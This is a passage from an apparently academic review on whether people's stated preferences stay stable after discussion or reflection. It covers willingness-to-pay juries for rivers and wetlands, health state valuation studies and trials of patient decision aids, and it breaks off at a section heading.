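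Either way, a person's answer can change while his views stay the same. The man who would pay £30 a year for a wetland in the morning and £50 after a day's discussion may have thought first about his own enjoyment and later about a household's fair share. If a researcher had asked him about both in the morning and again in the evening, he might have said £30 and £50 each time. His views would then be stable, and only his reading of the question would have changed.

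### Changing the question without a discussion

The wording of a question alone can encourage people to answer as citizens or as consumers. *Consumer versus citizen preferences in contingent valuation* reports a survey about conservation areas in Ilomantsi, Finland, that used different versions of the valuation question. With the citizen version, substantially fewer respondents offered nothing, fewer protested, and mean and median willingness to pay were higher.

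A recent Canadian experiment, *Dr. Jekyll ou Dr. Hyde, la dualité consommateur-citoyen*, compared two ways of introducing an animal welfare standard for milk. In the public version, the standard would be mandatory for all dairy producers, while in the private version, producers could choose whether to adopt it and shoppers could choose whether to buy the milk. People were willing to pay significantly more in the public version. The researchers ruled out strategic answers and greater price sensitivity among consumers as explanations. However, a mandatory standard helps far more cows than one shopper can, so a person with the same values in both roles might still pay more for it. The researchers sorted respondents into four profiles, from "basic consumers" to "citizens", which suggests that not everyone adopts the role a question is meant to prompt.

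### Juries that value a river

Álvarez-Farizo and Hanley (2006), in *Improving the Process of Valuing Non-Market Benefits*, combined new wording with discussion to value improvements in water quality under the European Water Framework Directive. According to Spash (2007), in *Deliberative Monetary Valuation (DMV) in Practice*, they first ran an ordinary choice experiment and then selected two groups of 12 people to meet three times, three or four days apart.

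At the first meeting, members chose between plans according to their own interests. At the second, they discussed what would be good and fair, then chose individually and confidentially on behalf of present and future generations in the area. At the third, each group chose together by majority vote, as long as the result made no member unhappy.

Choices at the first meeting were fairly similar to those in the survey. At the second, cost had no significant effect on choices, so the researchers could not put a money value on the improvements. Raising the river's ecology to the highest level ranked fifth in the survey and at the first meeting, but had become the top priority by the third. Álvarez-Farizo and Hanley concluded that moving from individual to collective choice changes both values and preferences. But every group went through the meetings in the same order, so the effects of the new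 wording, further discussion and practice cannot be separated. The voting rule may also have favoured plans that nobody strongly disliked.

A similar exercise gave a different result. Alvarez-Farizo and Barberán Ortí (2006), in *Preferencias expresadas sobre la Directiva Marco del Agua a través de técnicas*, convened two juries of 12 to consider plans for the Cidacos, a river in northern Spain. Each plan would add €1 to €15 a month to a household's shopping bill. At the first two meetings, members chose individually and anonymously, and at the first they were told to consider only their own interests. At the third, they chose as citizens and debated until they agreed.

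The researchers estimated how much weight each feature of a plan carried in the choices, and converted it into money:

WTP for a feature = weight on the feature ÷ weight on saving money

| Improvement | Meeting 1: own interests | Meeting 2: after discussion | Meeting 3: group decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| More varied plants, fish and birds | €6.19 a month | €8.63 | €7.85 |
| Cleaner, greener surroundings | €4.87 | €7.12 | €6.20 |
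| Guaranteed water supply | €5.96 | €6.58 | €5.69 |

Cost again lost statistical significance at the second meeting, but this is not good evidence that members stopped caring about it. The estimated weight on cost fell only from 0.093 to 0.073, well within the margin of error. The value of wildlife is calculated by dividing by this weight, so that small fall accounts for most of the value's apparent rise.

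Alvarez-Farizo and Barberán Ortí found no significant change in preferences over the three meetings. They suggest that members had been thinking as citizens from the start, despite being told to be selfish. When asked what had guided their choices, 71% said that everybody would benefit and 25% mentioned the effects on nature. If that interpretation is right, such an instruction does little to make people answer as consumers.

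The statistical test does not establish that preferences stayed the same. It compares how well separate models fit separate sets of answers. A proper test would check whether one model fits all the answers about as well as the separate models do. The third meeting also produced only 16 group decisions, compared with 192 individual choices at each earlier meeting. The researchers had also screened out people who refused to trade one feature of the river against another, and those people may have been the most likely to raise moral objections.

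Members' beliefs changed more clearly than their valuations. Their average rating of how likely the plan was to have its expected consequences rose from 2.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale. *Choice Modeling at the 'Market Stall'* (Alvarez-Farizo, Hanley and colleagues, 2007), a third study by some of the same researchers, found that moving to collective choice did change values and preferences, but that the change depended on the respondent's interests.

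### When members' preferences become more alike

In *Impacts from restoration strategies*, Álvarez-Farizo, Gil and Howard looked for citizen values in the differences between participants. They asked 25 people in Cumbria, England, and 17 in Zaragoza, Spain, to choose between ways of cleaning up after an imaginary nuclear accident. The clean-up could harm the landscape, historic buildings or animal welfare. To make the exercise realistic, the researchers told participants that their decisions would be binding.

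Each group met twice, five to seven days apart. At the first meeting, members in Cumbria differed significantly in how much they cared about the landscape and animal welfare, and members in Zaragoza differed over animal welfare and heritage. These differences had shrunk by the second meeting, except over animal welfare in Zaragoza. Álvarez-Farizo and colleagues took this convergence as a sign that people had moved from individual to community values.

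But as in the Colombian discussion groups, members may just have learned the same facts or imitated one another, and convergence is weak evidence about whether a person will give the same answer again.

The two groups then voted on the same 16 sets of options. Their individual choices at the second meeting had differed significantly between the two places, but their votes did not. This might mean that people in England and Spain share more values as citizens than as consumers. It might also mean that there were too few votes to detect a difference, and the researchers advise caution.

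*Addressing awareness gaps in environmental valuation*, a study of shoreline management on the Inner Forth in Scotland, separated the effects of learning and discussion. Participants' preferences diverged after they learned about the shoreline, then converged on its two most important features after they discussed it. Contradictory patterns of preference became less common, and willingness to pay fell substantially.

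### When discussion changes almost nothing

Brouwer, Powe and colleagues (1999), in *Public Attitudes to Contingent Valuation and Public Consultation*, interviewed 2,114 visitors to the Norfolk and Suffolk Broads, a large English wetland, about paying higher taxes to prevent flooding. They later held seven group discussions of the survey with 52 local respondents. The discussions lasted two to three hours and covered the flood scheme, what people's offers to pay meant, and whether surveys were a good way to inform such decisions.

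In all seven groups, most people said the discussion had helped them understand the questionnaire and feel more able to decide, but only three people said they would change their answers. When the researchers gave four of the groups a chance to do so, only one of the three did, and three groups unanimously saw no need to answer again.

This looks like good evidence of stability, but the participants were unusual. Many knew the area well, and 81% had supported paying for the scheme in principle. They had also answered a question about a tax-funded public programme, and most considered the Broads important to the nation. If they had answered as citizens from the start, the discussion had no consumer answers to replace. They may also have been reluctant to revise an answer after defending it in front of others.

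Spash describes a Scottish study with a similar result. Wendy Kenyon and Nick Hanley (2005) asked 44 people how much they would pay to restore a floodplain, before and after small-group discussion, and 14% changed their answers. A separate citizens' jury of 11 considered the same project without having to put a price on it. The jurors discussed its environmental and social effects but did not seem to think economic criteria were important. Asking people for a price before and after discussion may keep them thinking about prices throughout.

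### What a deliberated amount means

In cost–benefit analysis, economists treat each person's willingness to pay for a project as a measure of how much better off it makes them. They add up these amounts and compare the total with the project's cost. Bartkowski and Lienhoop report the objection that discussion encourages people to include other people's needs in their own amounts, so the analysis counts those needs twice.

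Suppose a park would be worth £10 to each of two neighbours and would cost them £12 each. If only their own interests count, the benefits are £20 and the cost is £24, so they should not build it. Now suppose each neighbour values the park at £5 more because the other would benefit. The total rises to £30, and the park seems worthwhile. But each neighbour would still pay £12 for something worth £10, and anyone who cares about the other's gains should also regret the other's £2 loss. A survey that arrives at £30 has counted the neighbours' concern for each other's benefits but not for each other's costs.

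The objection does not apply to every moral concern. If the extra £5 is for the herons in the park, nobody else has already counted it. In *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, a reply to Sagoff in the magazine Resources, Kopp argues that people's preferences can include ethical concerns about the state of society. On this view, economists can accept a citizen's answer as one more preference.

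Brouwer and colleagues found another possible source of double-counting. In one of their groups, most people said the cost of the flood scheme had influenced their answers. If people have already allowed for the cost when they state a benefit, an analyst who subtracts it again will undervalue the scheme.

If someone pays out of duty and expects to be worse off for it, her offer no longer measures her welfare. Sagoff would not regard that as a loss, since he doubts in *Environmental economics an epitaph* that satisfying preferences contributes much to social welfare.

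Alex Lo and Clive Spash (2013) contrast two uses of deliberation that follow from this dispute. Some researchers use it to refine economic preferences, by helping people understand the good and state more accurately what it is worth to them. Others use it to let people raise moral reasons, including the view that a price is the wrong way to decide. The same result can be a success for one purpose and a failure for the other. MacMillan and colleagues, for example, worried that participants in their goose study would use the extra time to work out a "fair" donation instead of the most they would pay, and wanted moderators to discourage this. Spash replies that it makes little sense to put people in a group and then exclude fairness from the discussion.

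Bartkowski and Lienhoop propose a different standard, taken from Amartya Sen. A choice is rational if the person can give reasons for it that she still accepts after examining them. It is reasonable if she can also defend it to others, including people with no stake in the outcome. Both selfish and moral reasons can meet this standard, and reasonable people may still disagree. Bartkowski and Lienhoop favour discussion followed by individual answers, because forcing a group to agree on one figure could hide real differences. They treat the resulting total as a contribution to public debate rather than a precise basis for a decision.

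This makes the method easier to defend but partly avoids the economists' objection, because a well-reasoned offer can still count a neighbour's benefit twice. It also leaves open whether people's answers are stable, since a person may have equally good reasons for offering £30 and £50.

Bartkowski and Lienhoop suggest that researchers could reduce one source of inconsistency. In their experience, participants do not always separate what they prefer under present constraints, such as their budget and existing institutions, from what they would prefer if those constraints changed. For example, a man might offer nothing for a wetland because he distrusts the agency that would spend the money, then offer £50 when he imagines a better one. They propose asking about each situation in a separate round, though they admit that this might demand too much of participants.

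### Whether the frame lasts

The jury studies show little about how people answer after they leave the jury. Members went home between meetings, but at the next meeting the researchers gave them new instructions or had them discuss the issue further. The studies ended with a group decision, and the researchers did not interview members later to see how they would answer alone.

The closest evidence comes from the Icelandic market stalls described earlier. Lienhoop and MacMillan gave participants information to take home and telephoned them a week later to ask again. According to Spash, five people who had named a sum they would accept for the loss of the wilderness now refused any sum, as did one who had been unsure. He estimates that they made up 20% to 25% of the people asked about compensation. Their moral objection seems to have grown stronger during the week, although the researchers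 had expected the extra time to help people weigh money against wilderness.

The sample was too small to establish a general pattern, and nobody telephoned a comparison group who had missed the discussion. A study in Nigeria by Kevin Urama and Ian Hodge (2006) suggests the opposite. They surveyed 108 people about the environmental damage from irrigation, then again six months later, after five one-hour education sessions on consecutive days. At first, 10% raised ethical objections to trading the environment for money, but most of them revised their position after the sessions. Urama and Hodge thought these people had come to understand the trade-off better. Spash objects that the five days of sessions reinforced the case for action. The study also does not show whether the new answers lasted, because it included only one survey after the sessions.

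A follow-up would need to test separately whether jurors' judgement as citizens is stable and whether they keep the citizen's point of view without a prompt. Researchers could telephone jurors a month later and ask a random third what the river is worth to them personally, another third what the community should pay, and the rest a neutral question. If jurors asked about the community repeat their earlier answers, their judgement as citizens is stable. If jurors asked the neutral question also give those answers, they have kept the citizen's point of view. Jurors with firm views about rivers could easily repeat their answers when asked as citizens, yet answer the neutral question as consumers once they are back to paying their own bills.

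## Discussion and long interviews in valuing health

Health economists ask two questions that roughly match this divide between what people want for themselves and what they think their community should do. In time trade-off, the exchange of years for health described earlier, respondents consider their own lives. A woman who thinks seven years in full health would be as good for her as ten with severe back pain gives life with that pain a weight of 0.7. A state she considers worse than being dead has a weight below zero.

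Person trade-off asks her to compare programmes for other people. One programme saves 100 people from dying and returns them to full health, and the other cures people who have the back pain. If she thinks the programmes are equally good when the second one cures 1,000 people, she values each cure at a tenth of a life. The formula is

weight = 1 − (people saved from death ÷ people cured)

which gives 0.9. Her time trade-off answer of 0.7 would imply that curing about 333 people is as good as saving 100 lives. She may well reject that, because it means letting 100 people die if the same money could relieve the pain of 334.

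Few people have ever faced either choice. *A new method for valuing health* explains that respondents have to imagine illnesses they have never had from short, abstract descriptions, and that some combinations of symptoms seem impossible to them. They may simplify the task by considering only some of the symptoms. Interviewers allow little time for the task and typically don't reflect people's answers back to them. *Experience-based utility and own health state valuation* adds that an EQ-5D description gives people little idea of how a health problem would affect their lives.

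### Interviewing people more than once

Shiell and colleagues based their finding of incomplete preferences, mentioned earlier, on 42 people who valued two health states twice, seven weeks apart. A third of them changed their answers. They did so deliberately, and suggested that the interview had made them think more deeply about their values. But people can invent a reason for an answer that changed by chance. A further interview would help distinguish these explanations, because people who have worked out a preference should keep it, while random answers will keep changing.

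A later experiment was better suited to testing whether reflection makes answers more stable. Shiell, Hawe and Fletcher (2003), in *Reliability of health utility measures and a test of values clarification*, interviewed people three times over five weeks and randomly assigned some of them to an exercise that encouraged reflection. After the first interview, these people received a booklet explaining what their answers implied and considered whether the answers still reflected their values. Average values did not differ significantly between the groups or over time. The exercise affected some individual answers, but the changes cancelled out. The averages do not show whether each person's second and third answers were closer together in the group that reflected.

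Other studies show how consistently people repeat their answers without discussion or long interviews. *Test–retest reliability of health state valuation techniques* (Robinson, 2011) used a postal survey of the general population, with 798 respondents. Depending on the health state, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.88 for time trade-off and from −0.17 to 0.82 for person trade-off. An intraclass correlation at or below zero means two answers from the same person were no closer than answers from two different people.

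People seem to remember or rediscover the order of health states more easily than the number of years they would give up. *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* reports a separate coefficient for each of 211 respondents, comparing their first and second answers. The median was 0.93 for ranking and 0.79 for time trade-off. These figures are not directly comparable with Robinson's, because differences between mild and severe states raise a coefficient calculated for one person.

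### Group discussion and time trade-off

*The effect of reflection and deliberation on health state values* (Karimi, Brazier and Paisley, 2019) is the most detailed study of discussion. The researchers recruited 62 people in Sheffield, many through the university, and held 13 meetings of two to seven people, each lasting about two hours. Two-thirds of the participants had a degree and a third were students. The researchers excluded five people who had filled in the time trade-off questions incorrectly, leaving 57.

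Participants first valued six health states alone, on paper. They then scored how each state would affect enjoyment, relationships, independence, dignity, activities and the burden on others, and how much each of these mattered to them. After a break they discussed their scores, and the facilitator stressed that they did not have to agree. Finally, they valued the six states again without seeing their earlier answers.

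The digits in each EQ-5D code in the table are the levels for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, in that order. Level 5 is the worst.

| Health state | Average value before | Average value after | People who raised their value | People who lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31131 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 24 | 15 |
| 11331 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 21 | 14 |
| 32322 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 19 | 23 |
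| 11334 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 21 | 26 |
| 44535 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 22 | 25 |
| 44553 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 23 | 22 |

On average, 75% of participants changed their value for a given state, and more than half of all values moved by at least 0.1. The average values changed little, by at most 0.058 (for state 44535), and none of these changes was statistically significant. Participants' values did not become more alike either, since the spread between people grew slightly for four states and shrank for two.

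The recordings suggest why people did not move in one direction. The researchers counted 33 disagreements. Participants agreed to differ in 19, moved on without resolving nine, and adopted another view in only five. They often attributed disagreements to age, personality, family support or past illness. For example, someone who wanted to look presentable in company was told that marriage might change that. Participants expressed uncertainty 47 times but mentioned changing their minds only 11 times. Three times, someone seemed surprised or had not considered a point, as when a participant who had assumed that doctors can control pain learned that some patients scream with it.

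Karimi and colleagues also used the conversations to predict the second set of values. Participants had spoken more favourably of 44553 than of 44535, and of 11331 than of 31131, but only the averages for the first pair swapped places. What people said in the discussion was therefore a poor guide to how their answers would change.

The study cannot show how much the discussion contributed, because nobody valued the states twice without one. Random error alone would make about as many values rise as fall, and 130 rose while 125 fell. If a comparison group had spent the time between the two booklets on something else and had also changed 75% of its values, the meeting would have had no visible effect on how much people's answers vary. If that group had changed only 40%, we could conclude that the meeting led people to reconsider. Xie, Wu and Chen (2022), in *Discrete choice experiment with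 duration versus time trade-off*, retested a representative sample in China after two weeks. Adding a discussion for a random half of such a sample would provide the missing comparison.

Some of the changes in Sheffield may not have been independent errors. Eight people raised every value they changed, and ten lowered every one. If each change were independent and equally likely to go up or down, someone who changed four or five values would move them all in the same direction only about one time in ten, although people who changed just one or two would do so much more often. Some participants may have become more or less willing to give up years of life in general. The discussion could have caused that, but so could a slightly different approach to the second booklet.

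Karimi and colleagues conclude that health services can keep using values from ordinary interviews to compare treatments, but that one person's values may be too unreliable to guide that person's own care. The first conclusion needs some caution. If answers about the severe states are about as repeatable as in ordinary retests, the average change has a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, so the study could easily have missed a shift of that size.

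### Why person trade-off gave a different result

Robinson and Bryan, in *Does the Process of Deliberation Change Individuals’ Health State Valuations?*, found that 74% of participants changed their person trade-off answers after discussion. Changes were about as common as in Sheffield, but the average values also moved. Robinson and Bryan see this as a challenge to the idea that people already have preferences about health states. *Let’s Think for a Minute* (2013), an article from ISPOR, a professional society for health economics, reports that they called for researchers to change how they carry out valuation.

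One explanation Karimi and colleagues offer is that person trade-off has lower test–retest reliability, as Robinson's postal survey showed. This could explain many individual changes. It explains a change in the average less convincingly, because random errors tend to cancel out, though a few extreme answers could still move the average in a small sample.

Their other explanation is that person trade-off raises questions of fairness. Robinson and Bryan's participants seem to have changed their answers partly because they realised they were preferring one group of patients to another, and partly because they discussed particular diseases. Other people can point out to the woman in the back pain example that her answer would let 100 patients die, which gives everyone in the room the same reason to reconsider. Hearing that a neighbour copes well with pain gives her much less reason to change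 how many of her own years she would give up.

This account is plausible, but the two studies also differed in their participants, facilitators and discussions. To test it, a researcher would have to hold the same kind of discussion for everyone and randomly assign people to one question or the other.

Karimi and colleagues knew of five earlier studies of discussion, including Robinson and Bryan's, and four of them reported that some values changed. Two of those four asked groups to reach a consensus, and a third invited people to amend their first answers instead of valuing the health states afresh. The fifth study found no change, but it used individual answers and its participants told one another little that was new. Discussion may therefore shift average values mainly when the question or the procedure makes the decision shared.

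### Setting values together

Some researchers want the public to set health values jointly and explain them. *Reasoning in the valuation of health‐related quality of life* describes a German pilot with the SF-6D, a questionnaire covering six aspects of health. Participants debated scores and weights and defended them from the public's point of view, but did not produce an agreed set. They considered how much a health state limits a person's autonomy, how much each improvement adds, and whether someone in that state could still satisfy their expectations. The pilot was not designed to show whether debate changes the values, which the paper leaves to a study with a complete, standardised procedure.

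*MCDA-based deliberation to value health states* also draws lessons from a pilot. It reports that discussion worked particularly well in small groups, but that participants found it hard to make decisions for the public when they had ethical concerns about rationing, and may have needed more information as they went along. The participants had a background in decision making and public health, which may have made the discussion easier and the ethical objections more prominent, so other groups might react differently.

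Another approach puts more effort into each respondent. *A new method for valuing health* proposes eliciting each person's own values for the whole range of health states, instead of having each respondent value a handful and estimating the rest from the whole sample. In a 2026 paper, Dowie modifies an online version of this method and argues that a complete set of personal values could also change how patients take part in decisions about their treatment. Such a set would be useful to a patient only if it stayed much the same from one week to the next, so retesting is even more important here than for a national average.

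### Which patients should have priority

Discussion has had clearer effects on opinions about whom a health service should treat first. Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson (1999), in *Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting*, invited patients from two general practices in York to meet twice, a fortnight apart, for about two hours each time. Sixty people came, in ten groups of five to seven. The moderators made sure everyone could speak but gave no extra information. Participants filled in a questionnaire early in the first meeting, before discussing its questions, and answered three of them again at the end of the second.

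In one question, participants judged whether each of 21 characteristics, such as being young, disabled or a smoker, should give a patient more or less priority. At first, about half wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs. After the discussions, many no longer did, and the change was significant for all three groups. Across the whole list, participants moved 105 answers from higher or lower priority to equal priority, and 17 the other way. They also became more sympathetic to health service managers and less keen on giving the public more say.

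Dolan and colleagues think people became reluctant to give clear-cut answers because they had realised how complicated the choices were. But there was no comparison group, and "the same priority" was the midpoint of the scale, so people answering a long list for the second time might drift towards the middle even without discussion.

Participants had become more lenient towards smokers and drinkers, but another answer in the same questionnaire fits poorly with this main result. When the researchers asked about people who are largely responsible for their own illness, without naming any habit, the number of participants who wanted to give them lower priority rose slightly, from 17 to 21, although many would put smokers and drinkers in that category. Participants may have decided that smokers are not really to blame, or the wording may have brought different patients to mind.

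The answers to that question also show that a total can stay steady while many individual answers change. The number who favoured equal priority went from 40 to 39, but 18 of the 60 participants changed their answer. Nine moved from equal to lower priority and six from lower to equal. The other three had at first wanted to give people responsible for their illness higher priority.

In *Does deliberation make a difference?*, Abelson, Eyles and colleagues (2003) compared groups of people in Canada who had different opportunities to deliberate about priorities for their community's health, measuring their views before and after. People's views seemed more open to change the more they deliberated, and more so when they met face to face than when they talked by telephone. But Abelson and colleagues also saw that discussion could entrench views, which would make them more stable without changing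 them.

Reckers-Droog, Jansen and colleagues (2020), in *How does participating in a deliberative citizens panel on healthcare priority setting*, studied 24 citizens in the Netherlands who discussed eight real-life questions about which treatments public insurance should cover. Afterwards, participants were more willing to set priorities and to take costs and cost-effectiveness into account, but their views on equal access, and on giving priority according to need and health gains, remained stable. This resembles the coastal survey in New Zealand, where people's general leanings were more stable than their exact rankings.

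The largest experiment separated the effect of discussion from that of information. Carman, Mallery and colleagues (2015), in *Effectiveness of public deliberation methods for gathering input on issues in healthcare*, asked Americans whether patients and doctors should be free to choose any treatment regardless of the medical evidence, or whether society should set limits. They randomly assigned people either to read material without discussing it or to take part in one of four kinds of deliberation, which ranged from a two-hour meeting to a 20-hour panel with seven experts. 961 people deliberated and 377 only read.

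Scores on a knowledge test rose by about 12 percentage points among those who deliberated and 8 among those who only read, so reading accounted for much of the gain. Attitudes changed little. The researchers compared each kind of deliberation with reading on six attitudes, and six of the 24 comparisons were significant, when chance would produce about one. The largest difference, 0.27 points on a five-point scale, was in how important the 20-hour panel thought it was to know the medical evidence. None of the four kinds of deliberation significantly changed views on whether children who need heart surgery should go to busier hospitals with better results, though every group had discussed a case about choosing between such hospitals.

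Members of the same group ended up answering little more alike than members of different groups. Differences between groups mostly accounted for less than 2% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 57% in Tufano's vinegar markets. At 2%, a group of 12 provides about as much information as ten independent people.

The comparison with readers is imperfect because about 91% of the people assigned to read took part, compared with 71% of those assigned to deliberate, and people who give up a weekend to discuss medical evidence may be unusually open to it. Carman and colleagues also placed some late recruits directly in the reading group. They surveyed attitudes once before and once after, so the results show how far opinions moved but not whether the changes lasted.

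Participants thought the discussions had affected them a good deal. On a scale from 1 to 4, they rated this effect between 3.0 and 3.4 on average, depending on the kind of deliberation. Changes of opinion in opposite directions may have cancelled out in the group averages, or people may have gained better reasons for the opinion they already held.

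## Trials of patient decision aids

Unlike most citizens who value imagined illnesses, patients who choose a treatment have to live with their answers. Clinicians can give these patients decision aids, such as leaflets, videos or websites, to use alone or during a consultation. A patient who uses an aid alone is reflecting rather than deliberating. In *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024) say that an aid must at least make the decision explicit, give evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and help people work out what matters to them.

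### What a patient does with an aid

Allen, McIlvennan and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of an Intervention Supporting Shared Decision Making for Destination Therapy*, tested a decision aid for people with end-stage heart failure who cannot have a transplant. Surgeons can give these patients an electric pump that moves blood out of the weakened heart. Knoepke, Chaussee and colleagues (2022), in *Changes over Time in Patient Stated Values and Treatment Preferences*, explain that about half of such patients die within a year without the pump, while those who have it live five years on average. But the pump can cause strokes and serious bleeding, and the patient will always need a caregiver and a reliable electricity supply. The aid consisted of a 26-minute video and an eight-page pamphlet, and clinicians had two and a half hours of training in supporting the decision.

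The researchers measured patients' values by asking them to mark an x on a line. One end stood for doing everything to live longer, even if that meant major surgery and dependence on a machine, and the other for living with whatever time was left, without the surgery or the machine. The researchers scored the mark from 1 (do everything) to 10. They used only this question because their earlier work had found that no other value mattered as much to this choice.

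Many aids include a values clarification exercise. In *Clarifying Values*, Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021) call an exercise explicit if people must interact with something or someone, for example by filling in a worksheet. An implicit method may just describe the options vividly or encourage people to think about what matters to them.

Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024), in *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, compared two explicit exercises. They asked 282 people who had had other cancers to imagine choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy for early lung cancer. Everyone read the same information, and one group did no exercise. A second group then ranked six features of treatment, such as side effects, from most to least important. A third group saw 12 pairs of unnamed treatments and marked how strongly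 they preferred one to the other. For example, one treatment might be very likely to have removed the cancer but have several severe side effects, while the other had almost no side effects but a less certain result. A computer used each person's answers to choose later pairs that would be hard to decide between, then showed them which features had mattered most to them.

### Knowledge, clarity and regret

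Stacey and colleagues' review is the latest from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It covers 209 randomized trials with 107,698 participants and 71 decisions, from cancer screening to joint replacement. The trials compared decision aids with usual care, which could be general information or nothing.

| Outcome | Trials | Participants | Average effect of an aid (95% confidence interval) | Certainty of the evidence |
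|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, out of 100 | 107 | 25,492 | 11.9 points higher (10.6 to 13.2) | High |
| Choice matches informed values | 21 | 9,377 | 1.75 times as likely (1.44 to 2.13) | Moderate |
| Conflict from feeling uninformed | 58 | 12,104 | 10.0 points lower (7.7 to 12.3) | High |
| Conflict from unclear values | 55 | 11,880 | 7.9 points lower (6.0 to 9.7) | High |
| Regret about the decision | 22 | 3,707 | 1.2 points lower (3.1 lower to 0.6 higher) | High that there is no difference |

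If 40% of patients would make an informed choice that matches their values under usual care, a ratio of 1.75 implies that 70% would do so with a decision aid. The match between values and treatment is called values–choice concordance. Because the outcome also requires the choice to be informed, better knowledge may account for some of the gain.

Decisional conflict is how uncomfortable people say they feel about a decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. It is similar to the stated certainty that economists measure, and is an equally indirect measure of stability. The regret scale is more direct because it includes whether people would make the same choice again. If decision aids helped patients make choices they would stand by, regret should fall, but on average it did not. However, regret also depends on how the treatment turns out, and people who can't undo an operation have reason to accept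 their choice.

### What explicit exercises add

Witteman and colleagues isolated the effect of values clarification exercises by comparing explicit methods with implicit ones or none. They found 33 articles describing trials of 43 methods. Explicit methods reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their stated values by four percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6) across the 11 trials that measured this. They also reduced decisional conflict by a fifth of a standard deviation across 14 trials. These gains are modest, and about two-fifths of all the trials used hypothetical decisions.

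Listing pros and cons is one such exercise, and students who did something similar when choosing posters were less satisfied with their choice. In the only trial in the review that measured regret after patients listed or weighed pros and cons, the exercise reduced regret. In another trial, a different exercise also reduced regret among men with prostate cancer.

The values people state depend partly on the exercise used to elicit them. Witteman and colleagues describe a trial in which men considered screening for prostate cancer. Men who chose between hypothetical tests were slightly less likely to name dying as the most important consideration, while those who did a rating and ranking exercise gave dying more importance. Neither exercise changed how many men intended to be screened. Similarly, people can rank programmes differently when they choose between them than when they match them.

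van Til, Peay and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, published in 2026, reviewed exercises that measure a patient's preferences numerically. Of the 50 studies they found, only nine were randomized trials. Seven studies compared decisional conflict with a control group, and three of these found that the exercise reduced it. van Til and colleagues could not identify a best method. They also found too little evidence to support Witteman and colleagues' suggestion that exercises work better when they show people which treatment fits their answers.

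One trial in their review, by Eden and colleagues (2009), measured consistency directly. Women deciding how to give birth set their priorities more consistently with a graphic, numerical format than with a verbal one. Both formats reduced decisional conflict by similar amounts, so the difference in consistency was not reflected in how well the women felt they had decided.

In the lung cancer experiment, neither exercise significantly changed decisional conflict or how clear people felt about their values. But the odds of making a concordant choice were about 2.4 times as high among people who compared pairs of treatments as among those who did neither exercise. How much this result means depends on how the researchers calculated concordance.

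### How researchers calculate concordance

Suppose five patients score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the heart pump question, so all of them lean towards doing everything to live longer. The patient who scores 1 declines the pump and the other four accept it. A researcher who expects everyone who leans that way to accept will be right about four of the five patients, or 80%. A researcher who instead divides the sample near its middle, between 3 and 4, will expect the patients who score 4 and 5 to decline, and will be right about only two of the five, or 40%.

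Allen and colleagues instead used Kendall's tau, a correlation that compares patients two at a time. A pair counts in favour of concordance if the patient who is keener to live longer accepts the pump and the other declines, and counts against it if they do the reverse. In a common version,

tau = (pairs in favour − pairs against) ÷ √(pairs with different scores × pairs with different choices)

The five patients form ten pairs, and the two scores differ in every pair. Four pairs include the patient who declined, and all four are discordant because that patient most wanted to live longer. Tau is therefore −4 ÷ √(10 × 4), or about −0.63. Depending on the formula, the same five patients' choices can appear to match their values well, match them poorly or run opposite to them.

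The result also depends on whether the choice is measured as the treatment patients say they chose or the treatment they received. Allen and colleagues ran their trial in six American hospitals, which switched from their usual materials to the aid at randomly assigned times. At one month, the correlation between patients' values and the treatment they said they had chosen was 0.48 with the aid and 0.17 without it, a significant difference. For the treatment patients had received by six months, the correlations were 0.26 with the aid and 0.27 without it. Doctors had judged 24% of patients in the aid group ineligible for the pump, compared with 8% of the others, so the treatment a patient received was often not the patient's decision.

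Even the favourable result is weakly supported. About 103 patients without the aid answered at one month, and all but eight of them had wanted the pump, so the low correlation depends heavily on how those eight marked the line. Patients who had the aid were also more often outpatients and had generally been ill for less time, because the hospitals enrolled them later in the trial.

Low concordance can also come from a poor question about values. In *Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, about 800 patients in family practices rated how important various aims would be in serious illness. The median rating was 10 out of 10 both for living as long as possible and for being comfortable and suffering as little as possible. Treatment that achieves one of these aims may prevent the other, so if someone gives every aim the top rating, the ratings can't show which treatment fits. Some ratings were also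 barely related to the treatment people said they would want.

### When stated values follow the choice

People can adjust their values to suit a choice, although researchers usually read concordance as a sign that they worked out their values first and chose accordingly. Imagine a man who decides on surgery because his brother had it. In a values exercise, he rates the importance of being certain that the cancer is gone as 10 out of 10, because that is the best argument for surgery. His choice now matches his stated values, but he has only learned how to justify it. If his brother had chosen radiotherapy, he might have given 10 to avoiding side effects and been just as concordant.

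In multicriteria decision analysis, people rate what matters to them and a computer shows how well each option fits their ratings. Witteman and colleagues found that this method produced more concordance between values and choices than other methods did, but warned that the exercise may be too similar to the outcome used to judge it. Someone who has just seen which treatment fits their ratings can score well by picking it, even if the ratings mean little.

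The heart pump trial could have had the same problem, because the researchers measured concordance with values that patients stated at one month. Knoepke and colleagues report that half the patients already had the pump by then. Someone who depends on a machine to stay alive has an obvious reason to call that acceptable. Patients whom doctors had judged ineligible were also more likely to change their stated values. They may have been coming to terms with being unable to have the treatment, though their health may also have differed from that of other patients.

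In the lung cancer experiment, people who did not do the pair-comparison exercise ranked the features only after choosing a treatment. This gave them a chance to fit their values to their choice, which should have raised their concordance, yet they scored lower. But the researchers also calculated concordance differently for the two groups. For people who compared pairs, they inferred which treatment a person should want from the feature with the highest calculated value. For the others, they used the feature ranked first, or the second if survival came first. They also devised the measure after collecting the data. Some of the exercise's apparent benefit may therefore come from how they measured concordance.

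A better test would record patients' values before they see the options or lean towards one, then check whether those values predict their later choice. Patients may reasonably revise their values as they learn more, so low concordance would not always mean a bad decision. Measuring values again some months later would help show whether the revision lasted.

### Randomized evidence on whether choices last

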